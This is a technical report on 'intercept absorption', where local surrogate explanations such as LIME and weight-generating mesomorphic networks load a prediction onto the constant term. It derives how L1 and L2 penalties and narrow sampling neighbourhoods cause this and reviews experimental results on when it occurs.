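# Intercept absorption in local surrogate explanations and its correction by priors and regularisation

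## Local surrogate models and the meaning of their constant term

A local surrogate model is a simple formula that imitates a complicated classifier for one input, or for that input and others close to it. People use it to explain single predictions, such as why a filter marked one comment as spam. The formula is usually linear, with a constant, known as the intercept or bias term, plus one term for each feature of the input. Each feature's term shows how far that feature pushed the prediction up or down. Sometimes, though, the constant accounts for nearly the whole prediction and the other terms stay close to zero, even though the classifier responds strongly to the features. The formula then matches the classifier's prediction but misrepresents how the features produced it. This report calls the fault "intercept absorption", as it has no established name.

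A classifier computes a number for each class and uses these numbers to choose a class. The prediction that a surrogate imitates is one of these numbers. It may be a probability between 0 and 1 or a logit, an unbounded score that the classifier converts into a probability in its last step. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define feature attribution as the decomposition of a single prediction into one contribution per feature. They distinguish it from causal analysis, which examines how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. A linear surrogate makes attribution easy because its output is already a sum of separate terms.

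### How LIME builds a surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the most widely used local surrogate methods. LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals. It alters the input many times, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that model, the numbers that multiply the features, are the explanation.

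The textbook chapter *LIME* gives an example in which a decision tree assigns the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. LIME deletes words at random and feeds the shortened comments to the tree. Each word becomes a feature, coded 1 if present and 0 if deleted. In the five variants the chapter lists, the tree outputs 0.99 when "channel!" is present and 0.17 when it is missing. LIME weights each variant by the share of words it keeps, so a variant missing one of the seven words has a weight of 0.86 and a variant missing three has a weight of 0.57. The fit gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient and gives "visit" and the smiley coefficients of zero. This agrees with a direct calculation on the probability scale, where a constant of 0.17, plus 0.82 if "channel!" is present, reproduces all five outputs.

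In general LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, z′ is the string of ones and zeros that describes it, and π(z) is its weight, which in the original method falls off as exp(−D²/σ²) with the distance D from the explained input. The last term, Ω, penalises complexity; Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of features in the explanation. For images the on/off features are super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME either leaves alone or greys out. If there are several classes, each gets its own surrogate.

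For tabular data, LIME builds its on/off features from ranges of values rather than from the presence or absence of words. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe the default procedure in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME splits each column into four bins at its quartiles and records which bin contains the input being explained. To generate a sample, it picks a random bin in each column and draws a value from that bin. It then codes each column as 1 if the sample falls in the same bin as the input and 0 otherwise. Samples with more 0s get less weight in the fit. According to the LIME package's documentation, the defaults for tabular data are 5,000 samples and ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients.

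This coding determines what a coefficient means. According to *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a LIME coefficient for tabular data compares a feature's value inside its present range with the same feature outside that range. In the limiting case where all samples count equally, Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas give the coefficient exactly as the average output inside the bin minus the average output outside it.

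The constant gets much less attention than the feature coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg include an intercept by adding a column of ones to the regression, but they remark that LIME in practice relies only on the other coefficients, and they give a formula for the intercept "for completeness' sake". The LIME package returns the intercept separately from the list of feature weights. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula for the linear surrogate shows no constant. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an application to energy systems, includes the constant in its formula but plots only the feature coefficients as bars. Someone looking at a chart of very short bars therefore cannot tell that the constant accounts for the rest of the prediction.

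### Networks that write the surrogate

LIME runs a new regression for every prediction it explains. Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2023), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, trained a single network to do the work for all inputs. Their weight-generating network takes an input x and puts out an intercept w₀(x) and a set of coefficients w₁(x), …, wₚ(x). The prediction is then

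w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₚ(x)xₚ,

and the contribution of feature j is wⱼ(x)xⱼ. One forward pass yields the whole formula. In classification the network produces one such formula per class, and the sum is a logit. Kadra and colleagues train the network on the true labels, so the generated formula is the predictor and explains itself. The same design can also imitate another classifier, with that classifier's outputs as the training targets.

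The two approaches constrain the constant term very differently. LIME fits a single intercept across thousands of altered copies of an input, so the intercept stays fixed while the features vary. A weight-generating network computes w₀(x) afresh from all the features of each input, so the term is constant only in the sense that no feature multiplies it. It can therefore follow the classifier's output from one input to the next even when every coefficient is zero.

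### What the constant stands for

Both methods end with a formula of the same shape for the explained input:

g(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ.

The intercept b₀ is the value of g where every feature equals zero. Which input that is depends on how the features are coded.

The intercept b₀ is the surrogate's output when every feature is zero. With raw features, such an input often could not exist, such as a patient of age zero with a blood pressure of zero, so the intercept has little meaning of its own. If the analyst first centres the features by subtracting each feature's average over the data, zero represents the average value and b₀ is the surrogate's output for the average input.

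With LIME's on/off features, b₀ is the predicted output when every feature is off. For a comment, this means all words are deleted, and in the spam example b₀ is 0.17. For an image, it means a uniformly grey picture. For a table, it means an input that falls in a different bin from the explained input for every feature, which is true of many different inputs. The explained input has every feature on, so the surrogate's prediction for it is b₀ plus the sum of all the coefficients.

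The choice of coding can change an explanation considerably while the surrogate stays the same. The PiML toolkit's documentation, *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*, explains one prediction of a bicycle rental model with and without centring. The hour of the day contributes more than any other feature without centring, but its contribution is negligible once the data are centred. The hour is 11 am, close to the average in the data, so its distance from the baseline is small. Its contribution therefore shrinks even if the coefficient stays the same, and the intercept absorbs the difference.

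*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) applies the same algebra to the first layer of a neural network. If every input shifts by a fixed vector m, changing the bias from b to b − w·m cancels the shift, so the weights, gradients and predictions stay the same.

### The recentring identity

A small invented example, with numbers easy to check by hand, shows what moves and what does not. Suppose that near some input a classifier's output is

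f(x) = 0.6 + 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂.

At x = (0.5, 0.8) the output is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.88. The faithful surrogate has the same intercept (0.6) and coefficients (0.4 and 0.1) as the classifier.

Now choose any baseline c = (c₁, …, cₚ), a reference input from which to count contributions. Adding Σ bⱼcⱼ to the surrogate and subtracting it again changes nothing, and regrouping the terms gives

b₀ + Σ bⱼxⱼ = (b₀ + Σ bⱼcⱼ) + Σ bⱼ(xⱼ − cⱼ).

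The bracketed term is the surrogate's output at the baseline. Each remaining term is a coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. Every choice of baseline c gives a correct decomposition of the same prediction, but the constant part's share changes with c. The table applies four baselines to the faithful surrogate.

| Baseline c | Constant part | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Sum |
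|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.99 | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

In the last row the baseline is the explained input itself, so the features appear to contribute nothing even though the surrogate is good. A constant part of 0.88 out of 0.88 therefore does not prove that the surrogate is faulty. The coefficients are still 0.4 and 0.1, and both contributions are nonzero for any baseline that differs from x in both features.

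A second surrogate, with intercept 0.88 and coefficients (0, 0), also gives exactly 0.88 at x. Because its coefficients are zero, its constant part is 0.88 and its contributions are zero in every row of the table, so changing the baseline cannot recover an effect that is missing from the coefficients.

The constant and the contributions in the identity must use the same baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define additive feature attribution as a constant plus one term per on/off feature, with LIME as one case. Their corollary for linear models measures contributions from the feature averages, wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), but pairs them with the raw intercept b. The sum equals the prediction only if Σ wⱼE[xⱼ] is zero. In the running example, with averages of 0.5 for both features, the sum is 0.6 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.63 instead of 0.88. The matching constant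 is b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ], here 0.85. SHAP, the method of that paper, has its own way of choosing a baseline. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use the identity correctly for a system that fits a separate linear rule to each input. They note that the constant then differs from input to input, since each rule has its own intercept and coefficients.

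### Defining intercept absorption

Moving the baseline changes the constant's share but not the coefficients, so intercept absorption is defined by the coefficients. It occurs when a surrogate reproduces the classifier's output through its intercept while its coefficients are much smaller than the classifier's real local effects. For a smooth classifier and numerical features, those effects are the slopes of the output at the explained input, 0.4 and 0.1 in the example. For on/off features, they are the changes in output when a feature switches off. The coefficients and effects must be in matching units, because a feature measured in centimetres has a coefficient a hundredth the size of the same feature in metres.

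Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, measured a case in which the size of the intercept would have been misleading. They trained a network of Kadra and colleagues' type on data generated from the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with a little noise, and examined the formula it produced for one test input, where the function's value is about 0.60.

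| | True local values | Network's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 |
| Effect of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 |

The network predicted well, with a mean squared error of 0.0115 on test data, where noise alone would give about 0.01. But its coefficients were nearly zero where the real effects were large. At this input, a faithful surrogate has an intercept of 0.968, and the two features, both negative, lower the prediction to 0.60. The faulty surrogate has absorbed the features' effects into its intercept, which is therefore only about 0.60. A check for large intercepts would have flagged the faithful surrogate instead of the faulty one.

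Zero coefficients are not enough to diagnose intercept absorption either, because the classifier may really be flat. The chapter *LIME* has a second comment, "PSY is a good guy", for which all the coefficients shown are zero. These zeros are correct, because the tree's prediction stays the same whichever word LIME removes. Eisenberg and colleagues report a more doubtful pattern for one variant of their system. For 43.8% of the inputs from real datasets, its coefficients for the predicted class are all zero, and the predictions vary only through the blended intercepts and which pre-fitted local rules are blended. They warn that a zero coefficient in their system does not mean that the prediction is independent of the feature, because the feature may still influence which rule the system applies.

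Weight-generating networks do not always end up this way. Kadra and colleagues tested theirs on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes. They used the formula generated for one point to classify that point's nearest neighbours, drawn in equal numbers from both classes. It classified 84% of them correctly with 10 neighbours and 77% with 200. A formula with zero coefficients would put every neighbour in the same class and score 50%, so the coefficients of these formulas carried information. Hammer and colleagues' network had the same architecture and the same kind of training objective. That objective rewards a correct output at each input but does not constrain how the formula divides that output between the intercept and the features.

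## Why matching outputs does not determine the feature effects

Output matching means training a surrogate only to reproduce the classifier's output. For one input x, a perfect match requires

b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ = f(x).

Matching the output at x gives one equation with p + 1 unknowns, the intercept and the p coefficients. Any coefficients satisfy it if the intercept is b₀ = f(x) − Σ bⱼxⱼ. In the earlier two-feature example, where the classifier's output at (0.5, 0.8) is 0.88, the equation is b₀ + 0.5b₁ + 0.8b₂ = 0.88. With the intercept listed first, the faithful surrogate (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and the absorbed one (0.88, 0, 0) both solve it. So does (2, 0, −1.4), in which x₂ appears to lower an output that it raises.

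Surrogates for real datasets have far more unknowns. Christine, a benchmark dataset in Hammer and colleagues' experiments, has 1,636 features, so a surrogate for one of its inputs has 1,637 unknowns, including the intercept, and still one equation. Having several classes makes the surrogate slightly more underdetermined, because adding the same amount to every class's intercept leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged.

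### More training data brings more unknowns

An ordinary linear regression avoids this problem because it uses the same intercept and coefficients for every data point, so a thousand points give a thousand equations for the same few unknowns. Methods such as LIME, which fit one surrogate to many altered copies of an input, also benefit from this, though they have other difficulties.

In a weight-generating network, each new point adds its own set of unknowns. With two features, 2,000 training points give 2,000 equations and 6,000 unknowns. One solution is

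w₀(x) = f(x), w₁(x) = … = wₚ(x) = 0.

Its error is zero at every input, including inputs outside the training set, but every explanation it gives is empty. For any functions w₁(x), …, wₚ(x), setting w₀(x) = f(x) − Σ wⱼ(x)xⱼ also makes the output exactly f(x) everywhere. Since all these solutions make identical predictions, enlarging the training set or measuring error on held-out data cannot distinguish them.

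In practice the network cannot choose each number separately, because the same parameters generate all of them. This does little to rule out the absorbed solution, which is easy to represent because any network that can imitate f can output its result as the intercept and set every slope to zero. For a smooth classifier, the faithful solution requires the network to output p slopes as well, and the corresponding intercept, f(x) − Σ xⱼ ∂f/∂xⱼ.

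The product rule shows where the missing effects go. If g(x) = w₀(x) + Σ wⱼ(x)xⱼ is the network's prediction, its slope in feature k is

∂g/∂xₖ = wₖ(x) + ∂w₀/∂xₖ + Σⱼ xⱼ ∂wⱼ/∂xₖ.

The explanation includes only the first term, wₖ(x). The other terms describe how the intercept and the coefficients change with the input. In the absorbed solution, wₖ is zero and the second term accounts for the whole slope, so the explanation shows no effect for the feature even though the network responds to it correctly.

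Researchers knew about the general problem before anyone studied the intercept's part in it. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) considered models of the form θ(x)ᵀx, where a neural network supplies the coefficients θ(x), and remarked that without further constraints such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) likewise warns of unstable and inconsistent interpretations where explicit constraints are missing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left the intercept out of their formula, so they described only the freedom to move effects between features. An intercept that varies with the input can also absorb those effects.

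### What a penalty on the weights selects

Different weights can produce the same output, so some other part of the training has to determine which weights the model learns. Often this is a penalty on their size. The physics study *Interpretable and unsupervised phase classification* (2020) deliberately added an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights, to a linear model intended for interpretation. The penalty was too weak to change the predictions noticeably, but it removed the remaining freedom in the parameters.

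A penalty can reduce infinitely many solutions to one, but for a weight-generating network, that solution does not depend on the classifier's slopes. The following calculations show this for a single input and a penalty on all the weights, including the intercept.

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Write z = (1, x₁, …, xₚ) for the numbers that multiply the weights, so that the intercept's multiplier is 1. Any solution that matches the output satisfies

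|f(x)| = |Σ bⱼzⱼ| ≤ max|zⱼ| · Σ|bⱼ|.

The sum of absolute weights therefore cannot be smaller than |f(x)| / max|zⱼ|, and it equals this minimum only if all the weight is on the largest entry of z. When every feature value is below 1 in absolute value, the largest entry is the intercept's 1, so minimising the L1 penalty gives b₀ = f(x) and sets every coefficient to zero. In the example, raising the intercept by one unit raises the output by 1, compared with 0.8 for b₂ and 0.5 for b₁, so using the intercept alone reaches 0.88 with the smallest sum of absolute weights.

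An L2 penalty spreads the weight instead. The solutions of the matching equation form a flat surface, and the point on it closest to zero lies in the direction of z. The smallest L2 solution is therefore

b = f(x) · (1, x₁, …, xₚ) / (1 + ‖x‖²),

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared feature values. The intercept's share of the prediction is 1 / (1 + ‖x‖²). For x = (0.5, 0.8) this is 1/1.89, or 53%.

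| Surrogate | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Smallest L1 | 0.880 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Smallest L2 | 0.466 | 0.233 | 0.372 | 1.07 | 0.41 |
| All on x₁ | 0 | 1.760 | 0 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| All on x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1.100 | 1.10 | 1.21 |

All five rows give an output of 0.88. The L2 row ranks the features wrongly, although its positive coefficients and moderate intercept may make it look reasonable. The classifier is four times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but the L2 surrogate gives x₂ the larger coefficient. The L2 coefficients are proportional to the feature values, 0.5 and 0.8, and depend on the classifier only through its output. A classifier that ignored x₂ but also gave 0.88 here would get the same coefficients.

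The selection also depends on units. Suppose x₁ is a length of 0.5 metres and someone re-enters it as 50 centimetres, with the classifier and the input otherwise unchanged. Its multiplier is now by far the largest, so the L1 penalty moves everything from the intercept to x₁. This gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.0176 per centimetre, when its true effect is 0.004 per centimetre.

Leaving the intercept out of the penalty, as statisticians usually do, makes absorption worse for a weight-generating network. The network can then set w₀(x) = f(x) and all feature coefficients to zero, which gives zero error and zero penalty at every input. Any other solution has a positive error or a positive penalty at some input.

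Removing the penalty does not reliably help either. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the weights for one input directly, starting from zero. Each step changes the weights in proportion to (1, x₁, …, xₚ), because these are the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. The descent therefore ends at the solution with the smallest L2 norm, even without a penalty. A real network shares parameters across inputs, so it may end at a different solution, but no term in the objective moves it towards the classifier's slopes.

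### When the intercept should not absorb the prediction

By the same derivation, an L1 penalty moves the weight away from the intercept when any feature value exceeds 1 in size. This is common with standardised features, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If two such features are independent and normally distributed, both are below 1 in size for 47% of inputs. With ten features, all of them are below 1 in size for only 2% of inputs. When there are many features, the L1 solution therefore usually puts everything on the most extreme one. With p features, the L2 solution gives the intercept a share of roughly 1/(1 + p), or about 5% with 20 features. The coefficients are still wrong, but a reader would see misplaced effects rather than missing ones. If the features lie between 0 and 1, matching the output with the intercept never incurs a larger penalty than matching it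 with a single feature, and the penalties are equal for an on/off feature that is on.

Hammer and colleagues give an example of misplaced feature effects. Their function, x₁ + 3x₂, equals 14 at (2, 4). A network could assign a coefficient of 7 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ and still produce the right output. They argue that an L1 penalty encourages this concentration of weight on a single feature. The derivation supports the general argument but not this particular solution, because its absolute weights add up to 7, while those of the true coefficients add up to 4. Among the coefficients that give 14, the L1 penalty is smallest with 3.5 on x₂, the larger input, and 0 on x₁.

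Some designs rule out intercept absorption by using one intercept for all inputs, so it cannot change with the output from one input to the next. *NIMO* (2025) does this and multiplies each global coefficient by a correction that depends only on the other features. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues introduced another such design, ILLUME, in *Explanations Go Linear* (2025). For each input, its network generates a linear map without a bias term, and a single logistic regression then approximates the classifier on the transformed data. In both designs, effects can still shift from one feature to another without changing the output, because one equation with p unknowns has many solutions whenever p is above 1. ILLUME includes a separate stability penalty to discourage such shifts.

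Smoothness can also help. If the intercept and the coefficients change very slowly around an input, the extra terms in the product rule are small, and each coefficient has to be close to the real slope. The condition must cover the intercept, because coefficients that are zero everywhere satisfy a smoothness requirement on the coefficients alone, and absorption can still occur.

*LiD-GLM* (2026) describes a related case, in which a flexible nonlinear part added to a linear model can absorb or cancel the linear effects. To reduce this, training starts from the weights of an already fitted linear model, and a constraint limits how quickly the nonlinear part can change. These measures do not remove the ambiguity completely, so after training *LiD-GLM* also subtracts from the nonlinear part whatever a linear function of the features could reproduce.

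### The Interpretable Mesomorphic Network

Kadra and colleagues call their weight-generating network the Interpretable Mesomorphic Network. The adjective comes from chemistry, where it describes an intermediate phase of matter such as a liquid crystal. Here it refers to a model that is both deep and linear. Training minimises

Σₙ [ L(yₙ, g(xₙ)) + λ‖w(xₙ)‖₁ ],

where L measures the prediction error on example n and λ sets the strength of an L1 penalty on the generated weights. The weight vector w(xₙ) includes the intercept, so the L1 derivation applies to this objective directly.

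Kadra and colleagues justify using wⱼ(x)xⱼ as a feature's contribution by asking how much the output changes if the feature becomes zero. They hold the rest of the formula, including all the generated weights, at its values for the original input. But a network that received the altered input would generate new weights, so its output could change by a very different amount. Suppose a network reproduces the running example's outputs through its intercept alone. Setting x₁ to zero in its formula for (0.5, 0.8) leaves the output at 0.88, so x₁ appears to contribute nothing. But giving the network the input (0, 0.8) lowers the output to 0.68.

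### The collapse in a controlled test

The test on the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ in the previous section comes from a June 2026 paper by Hammer and colleagues. They drew both features from a standard normal distribution, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and used 2,000 points for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. Because of the product term, the true slopes vary with the input. The slope is 1 + x₂ for the first feature and 1 + x₁ for the second. They examined an arbitrarily chosen test input, (−0.0951, −0.3330).

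They ran the test with two versions of the backbone, the part of the network that generates the weights. One was a plain multilayer network. The other was TabResNet, a network for tabular data with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The table compares both results, obtained without the correction Hammer and colleagues propose, with the true values and the L1 derivation's prediction.

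| | True values | L1 prediction | Plain network | TabResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.599 | 0.593 | 0.888 |
| Coefficient of x₁ | 0.667 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.488 |
| Coefficient of x₂ | 0.905 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.702 |
| Output at the input | 0.604 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.54 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 2.08 |
| Test error | 0.0100 | – | 0.0115 | 0.0444 |

The prediction follows from the penalty strength, λ = 0.01. Both feature values are below 1 in size, so all the weight should go to the intercept. Assuming squared error, the intercept then minimises (0.6036 − b₀)² + 0.01|b₀|, which gives b₀ = 0.6036 − 0.005 = 0.5986. The plain network's intercept is within 0.006 of this, and its coefficients are within 0.01 of zero. Differences this small are unremarkable, because the network's test error beyond the noise corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.04. The smallest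 L2 solution is a much worse match for the network's intercept and coefficients, with an intercept of 0.539 and coefficients of −0.051 and −0.179, which both have the wrong sign.

Even a λ of 0.01 matters here. At this input the L1 penalty is 0.0254 for the faithful weights and 0.0060 for the absorbed weights, and the difference of 0.019 is almost twice the error that the noise alone causes. Hammer and colleagues chose λ from 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so every option included a penalty. The test therefore shows absorption under an L1 penalty, but we cannot tell from it whether the plain network would have collapsed without one.

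The result also covers only one input and one random seed. The derivation predicts complete absorption at this input, but for 53% of inputs drawn from the same distribution, at least one feature has an absolute value above 1. At (2, 0.5), for example, the function's value is 4.5. Ignoring the small effect of λ, the L1 solution gives x₁ a coefficient of 2.25 and everything else zero, whereas the true slopes are 1.5 and 3. A real network would probably switch from the intercept to a feature more gradually, so its behaviour near the switch is hard to predict from the formula.

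With the same λ, TabResNet did not collapse, and it recovered 73% of the true effect of x₁ and 78% of the effect of x₂. But its test error was almost four times the plain network's, and the sum of its absolute weights at this input was more than three times as large. If test error reflects training error, TabResNet did worse on both terms of the objective. This suggests that it avoided absorption because its training did not reach the objective's minimum, and that better training with the same objective might have made its explanations worse.

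### The evidence for the network's explanations

Kadra and colleagues tested their explanations in several ways, but not all of their results bear on absorption. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between their network and TabResNet or the tree-based method CatBoost on a benchmark of 35 datasets. This comparison cannot reveal absorption, because the absorbed solution preserves accuracy. The two-crescent experiment described earlier is more relevant, since its result depended on nonzero coefficients.

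They also averaged the absolute contributions over whole datasets to rank the features. On a dataset of mushrooms, the network ranked odour first, and odour alone is enough to identify edible mushrooms with over 98.5% accuracy. On census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, it ranked capital gains first and years of education second. Removing the network's top-ranked feature reduced accuracy more than removing the top-ranked feature of any of the four methods they compared it with. These rankings would be hard to explain if the coefficients were noise. But the rankings are little evidence of the coefficients' size, because dividing every coefficient by 100 and moving the difference into the intercept would leave the rankings the same.

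Their best evidence comes from XAI-Bench, a set of artificial tasks with known feature effects. On the linear task, the network's contributions had a correlation of 0.999 with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features using a method from game theory. A correlation is also unaffected by uniform shrinkage, but Kadra and colleagues reported infidelity too, which does depend on size. Infidelity is the squared gap between the model's response to a small change in the input and the response the explanation predicts. The network scored 0.007 on the linear task, level with LIME and SHAP, against 0.219 for random explanations. On the two harder tasks, it had the lowest infidelity of all nine methods, but its correlation with Shapley values was weaker, at 0.741 and 0.875, while a variant of SHAP reached 0.999 on both.

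Kadra and colleagues got these results with a TabResNet backbone and λ = 0.1, ten times the strength in Hammer and colleagues' test. So a stronger L1 penalty does not always cause a collapse in practice, even though the objective's minimum has one. Hammer and colleagues later ran the same three kinds of task with four backbones and ten random seeds. They divided infidelity by the variance of the input changes, which makes it roughly the mean squared error of the coefficients. These are the scores without their correction:

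| Backbone | Linear task | Non-linear task | Piecewise task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.96 | 1.15 | 4.47 |
| TabResNet | 0.02 | 0.30 | 3.95 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.00 | 0.70 | 19.11 |
| NODE | 0.03 | 0.84 | 3.12 |

FT-Transformer is a transformer for tabular data, and NODE is a network built from differentiable decision trees. On the linear task, only the plain network fails, and the TabResNet score agrees with the good result Kadra and colleagues reported. On the piecewise task, where the output changes in steps, all four backbones have large errors. The scores do not show whether the missing effects went into the intercept or into other features. Determining that requires the individual weights, which Hammer and colleagues give only for the single input in their two-feature test.

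## How shrinkage and narrow neighbourhoods flatten a fitted surrogate

LIME fits each surrogate to many samples, so it has little of the freedom that a weight-generating network has. Its coefficients can still be close to zero even when the classifier responds strongly to the features. This happens when the samples carry too little information to outweigh a penalty on large coefficients. The intercept then accounts for most of the surrogate's prediction, because the penalty usually doesn't apply to it.

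### A ridge penalty on one feature

Suppose the surrogate has a single feature z. Sample i has weight πᵢ, and the classifier's output for it is yᵢ. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared coefficient, minimises

Σ πᵢ(yᵢ − b₀ − bzᵢ)² + λb²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best intercept for any given b is

b₀ = ȳ − b·z̄,

where ȳ and z̄ are the weighted averages of the output and the feature. Substituting this back leaves a problem in b alone, with the solution

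b = Szy / (Szz + λ).

Here Szz = Σ πᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)² measures how much the feature varies in the weighted sample, and Szy = Σ πᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) measures how the feature and the output vary together. Without a penalty, the slope would be Szy/Szz. The penalty multiplies that slope by Szz/(Szz + λ), and the intercept changes to compensate.

Suppose a classifier outputs 0.5 + 0.4z, z is on in half of 1,000 samples, and λ = 1. If every sample has weight 1, Szz is 250 and Szy is 100, so b = 100/251, or about 0.398. If every sample has weight 0.001, both sums are a thousand times smaller but λ is still 1, so b = 0.1/1.25 = 0.08 and b₀ = 0.7 − 0.04 = 0.66. The samples contain no noise, so the second fit loses four fifths of the effect only because the weights are small relative to the penalty.

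With z on, as in the explained input, the flattened surrogate predicts 0.66 + 0.08 = 0.74, which is below the model's output of 0.9. This calculation assumes that the weights do not depend on z. LIME's weights do, so the next table gives weight 1 to the 500 samples with z on and a smaller weight to the 500 with z off.

| Weight of samples with z off | Szz | Coefficient b | Intercept b₀ | Prediction with z on |
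|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.398 | 0.501 | 0.899 |
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.899 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.766 | 0.900 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.89998 | 0.900 |

The prediction is now right in every row, and the last row is a clear case of intercept absorption. The total weight never drops below 500 here, so the effect does not require a small total. How much the coefficient shrinks depends on the size of the penalty relative to Szz, which is the total weight multiplied by the feature's weighted variance. Szz is smaller when the weights are small, which reduces the total, or when they are concentrated on the explained input, which reduces the variance.

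### Exact zeros from an L1 penalty

Replacing λb² with λ|b| changes the solution to

b = (|Szy| − λ/2) / Szz, with the sign of Szy, if |Szy| is above λ/2, and b = 0 otherwise.

The ridge penalty shrinks a slope by a proportion, so the slope gets small without reaching zero. The L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from |Szy|, so an effect below the threshold disappears completely. For the same classifier, with equal weights and λ = 1:

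| Weight of every sample | Ridge coefficient | Ridge intercept | L1 coefficient | L1 intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 | 0.501 | 0.398 | 0.501 |
| 0.01 | 0.286 | 0.557 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.660 | 0 | 0.700 |

The L1 coefficient reaches zero when the weight per sample falls to 0.005. With several uncorrelated features that vary equally, the ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient in the same proportion and preserves their ranking. An L1 penalty sets the weakest coefficients to zero first. If every effect falls below the penalty's threshold, the surrogate is a constant.

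### LIME's default settings

The bandwidth σ in LIME's weight formula sets the size of the neighbourhood. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the package's code, as of April 2022, used ridge regression from the scikit-learn library for tabular data, with the default penalty of 1. That regression fits an intercept without penalising it, so the formulas above apply.

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as √(0.75d) for d features. A sample that differs from the explained input in k bins then has weight exp(−k/(1.5d)), which is at least 0.51 even if all its bins differ. LIME samples the features independently and the weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the features stay uncorrelated in a large weighted sample and the one-feature formula applies to each coefficient separately. With ten features, four bins per feature and the default 5,000 samples, Szz averages about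 590, so the penalty removes only 0.2% of each coefficient. This agrees with their observation that the default ridge fit is indistinguishable from one without a penalty.

Coefficients shrink quickly as the bandwidth narrows. In the same setting, if we replace the random sums with their averages, a coefficient keeps 97% of its unpenalised size at a bandwidth of 1, 78% at 0.75 and 3% at 0.5. A stronger penalty has a similar effect at a wide bandwidth. When Garreau and von Luxburg raised λ to 1,000 at a bandwidth of 10, the coefficients shrank towards zero. The formula predicts that they would keep a little under half their unpenalised size.

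### Studies of narrow bandwidths

Researchers described the flattening several years before anyone measured it in weight-generating networks. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of tabular LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They pointed out that if the bandwidth is too small, only samples very close to the explained input have any weight. After binning, these samples all have every feature on, so the surrogate becomes a constant. They left the penalty out of their analysis but expected it to make zero coefficients more likely.

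Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, observed such a collapse when they used LIME without binning to explain a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on a dataset of wines. When they set the bandwidth to 0.1, instead of the 0.75 they give as the default, every coefficient was zero. Almost all the weight was on the explained input, so the other samples hardly influenced the fit. That alone would leave the coefficients undetermined, but LIME's ridge penalty pulls coefficients that the data do not determine to zero. The forest itself may also partly explain the zeros, because a random forest's output is flat over small enough regions.

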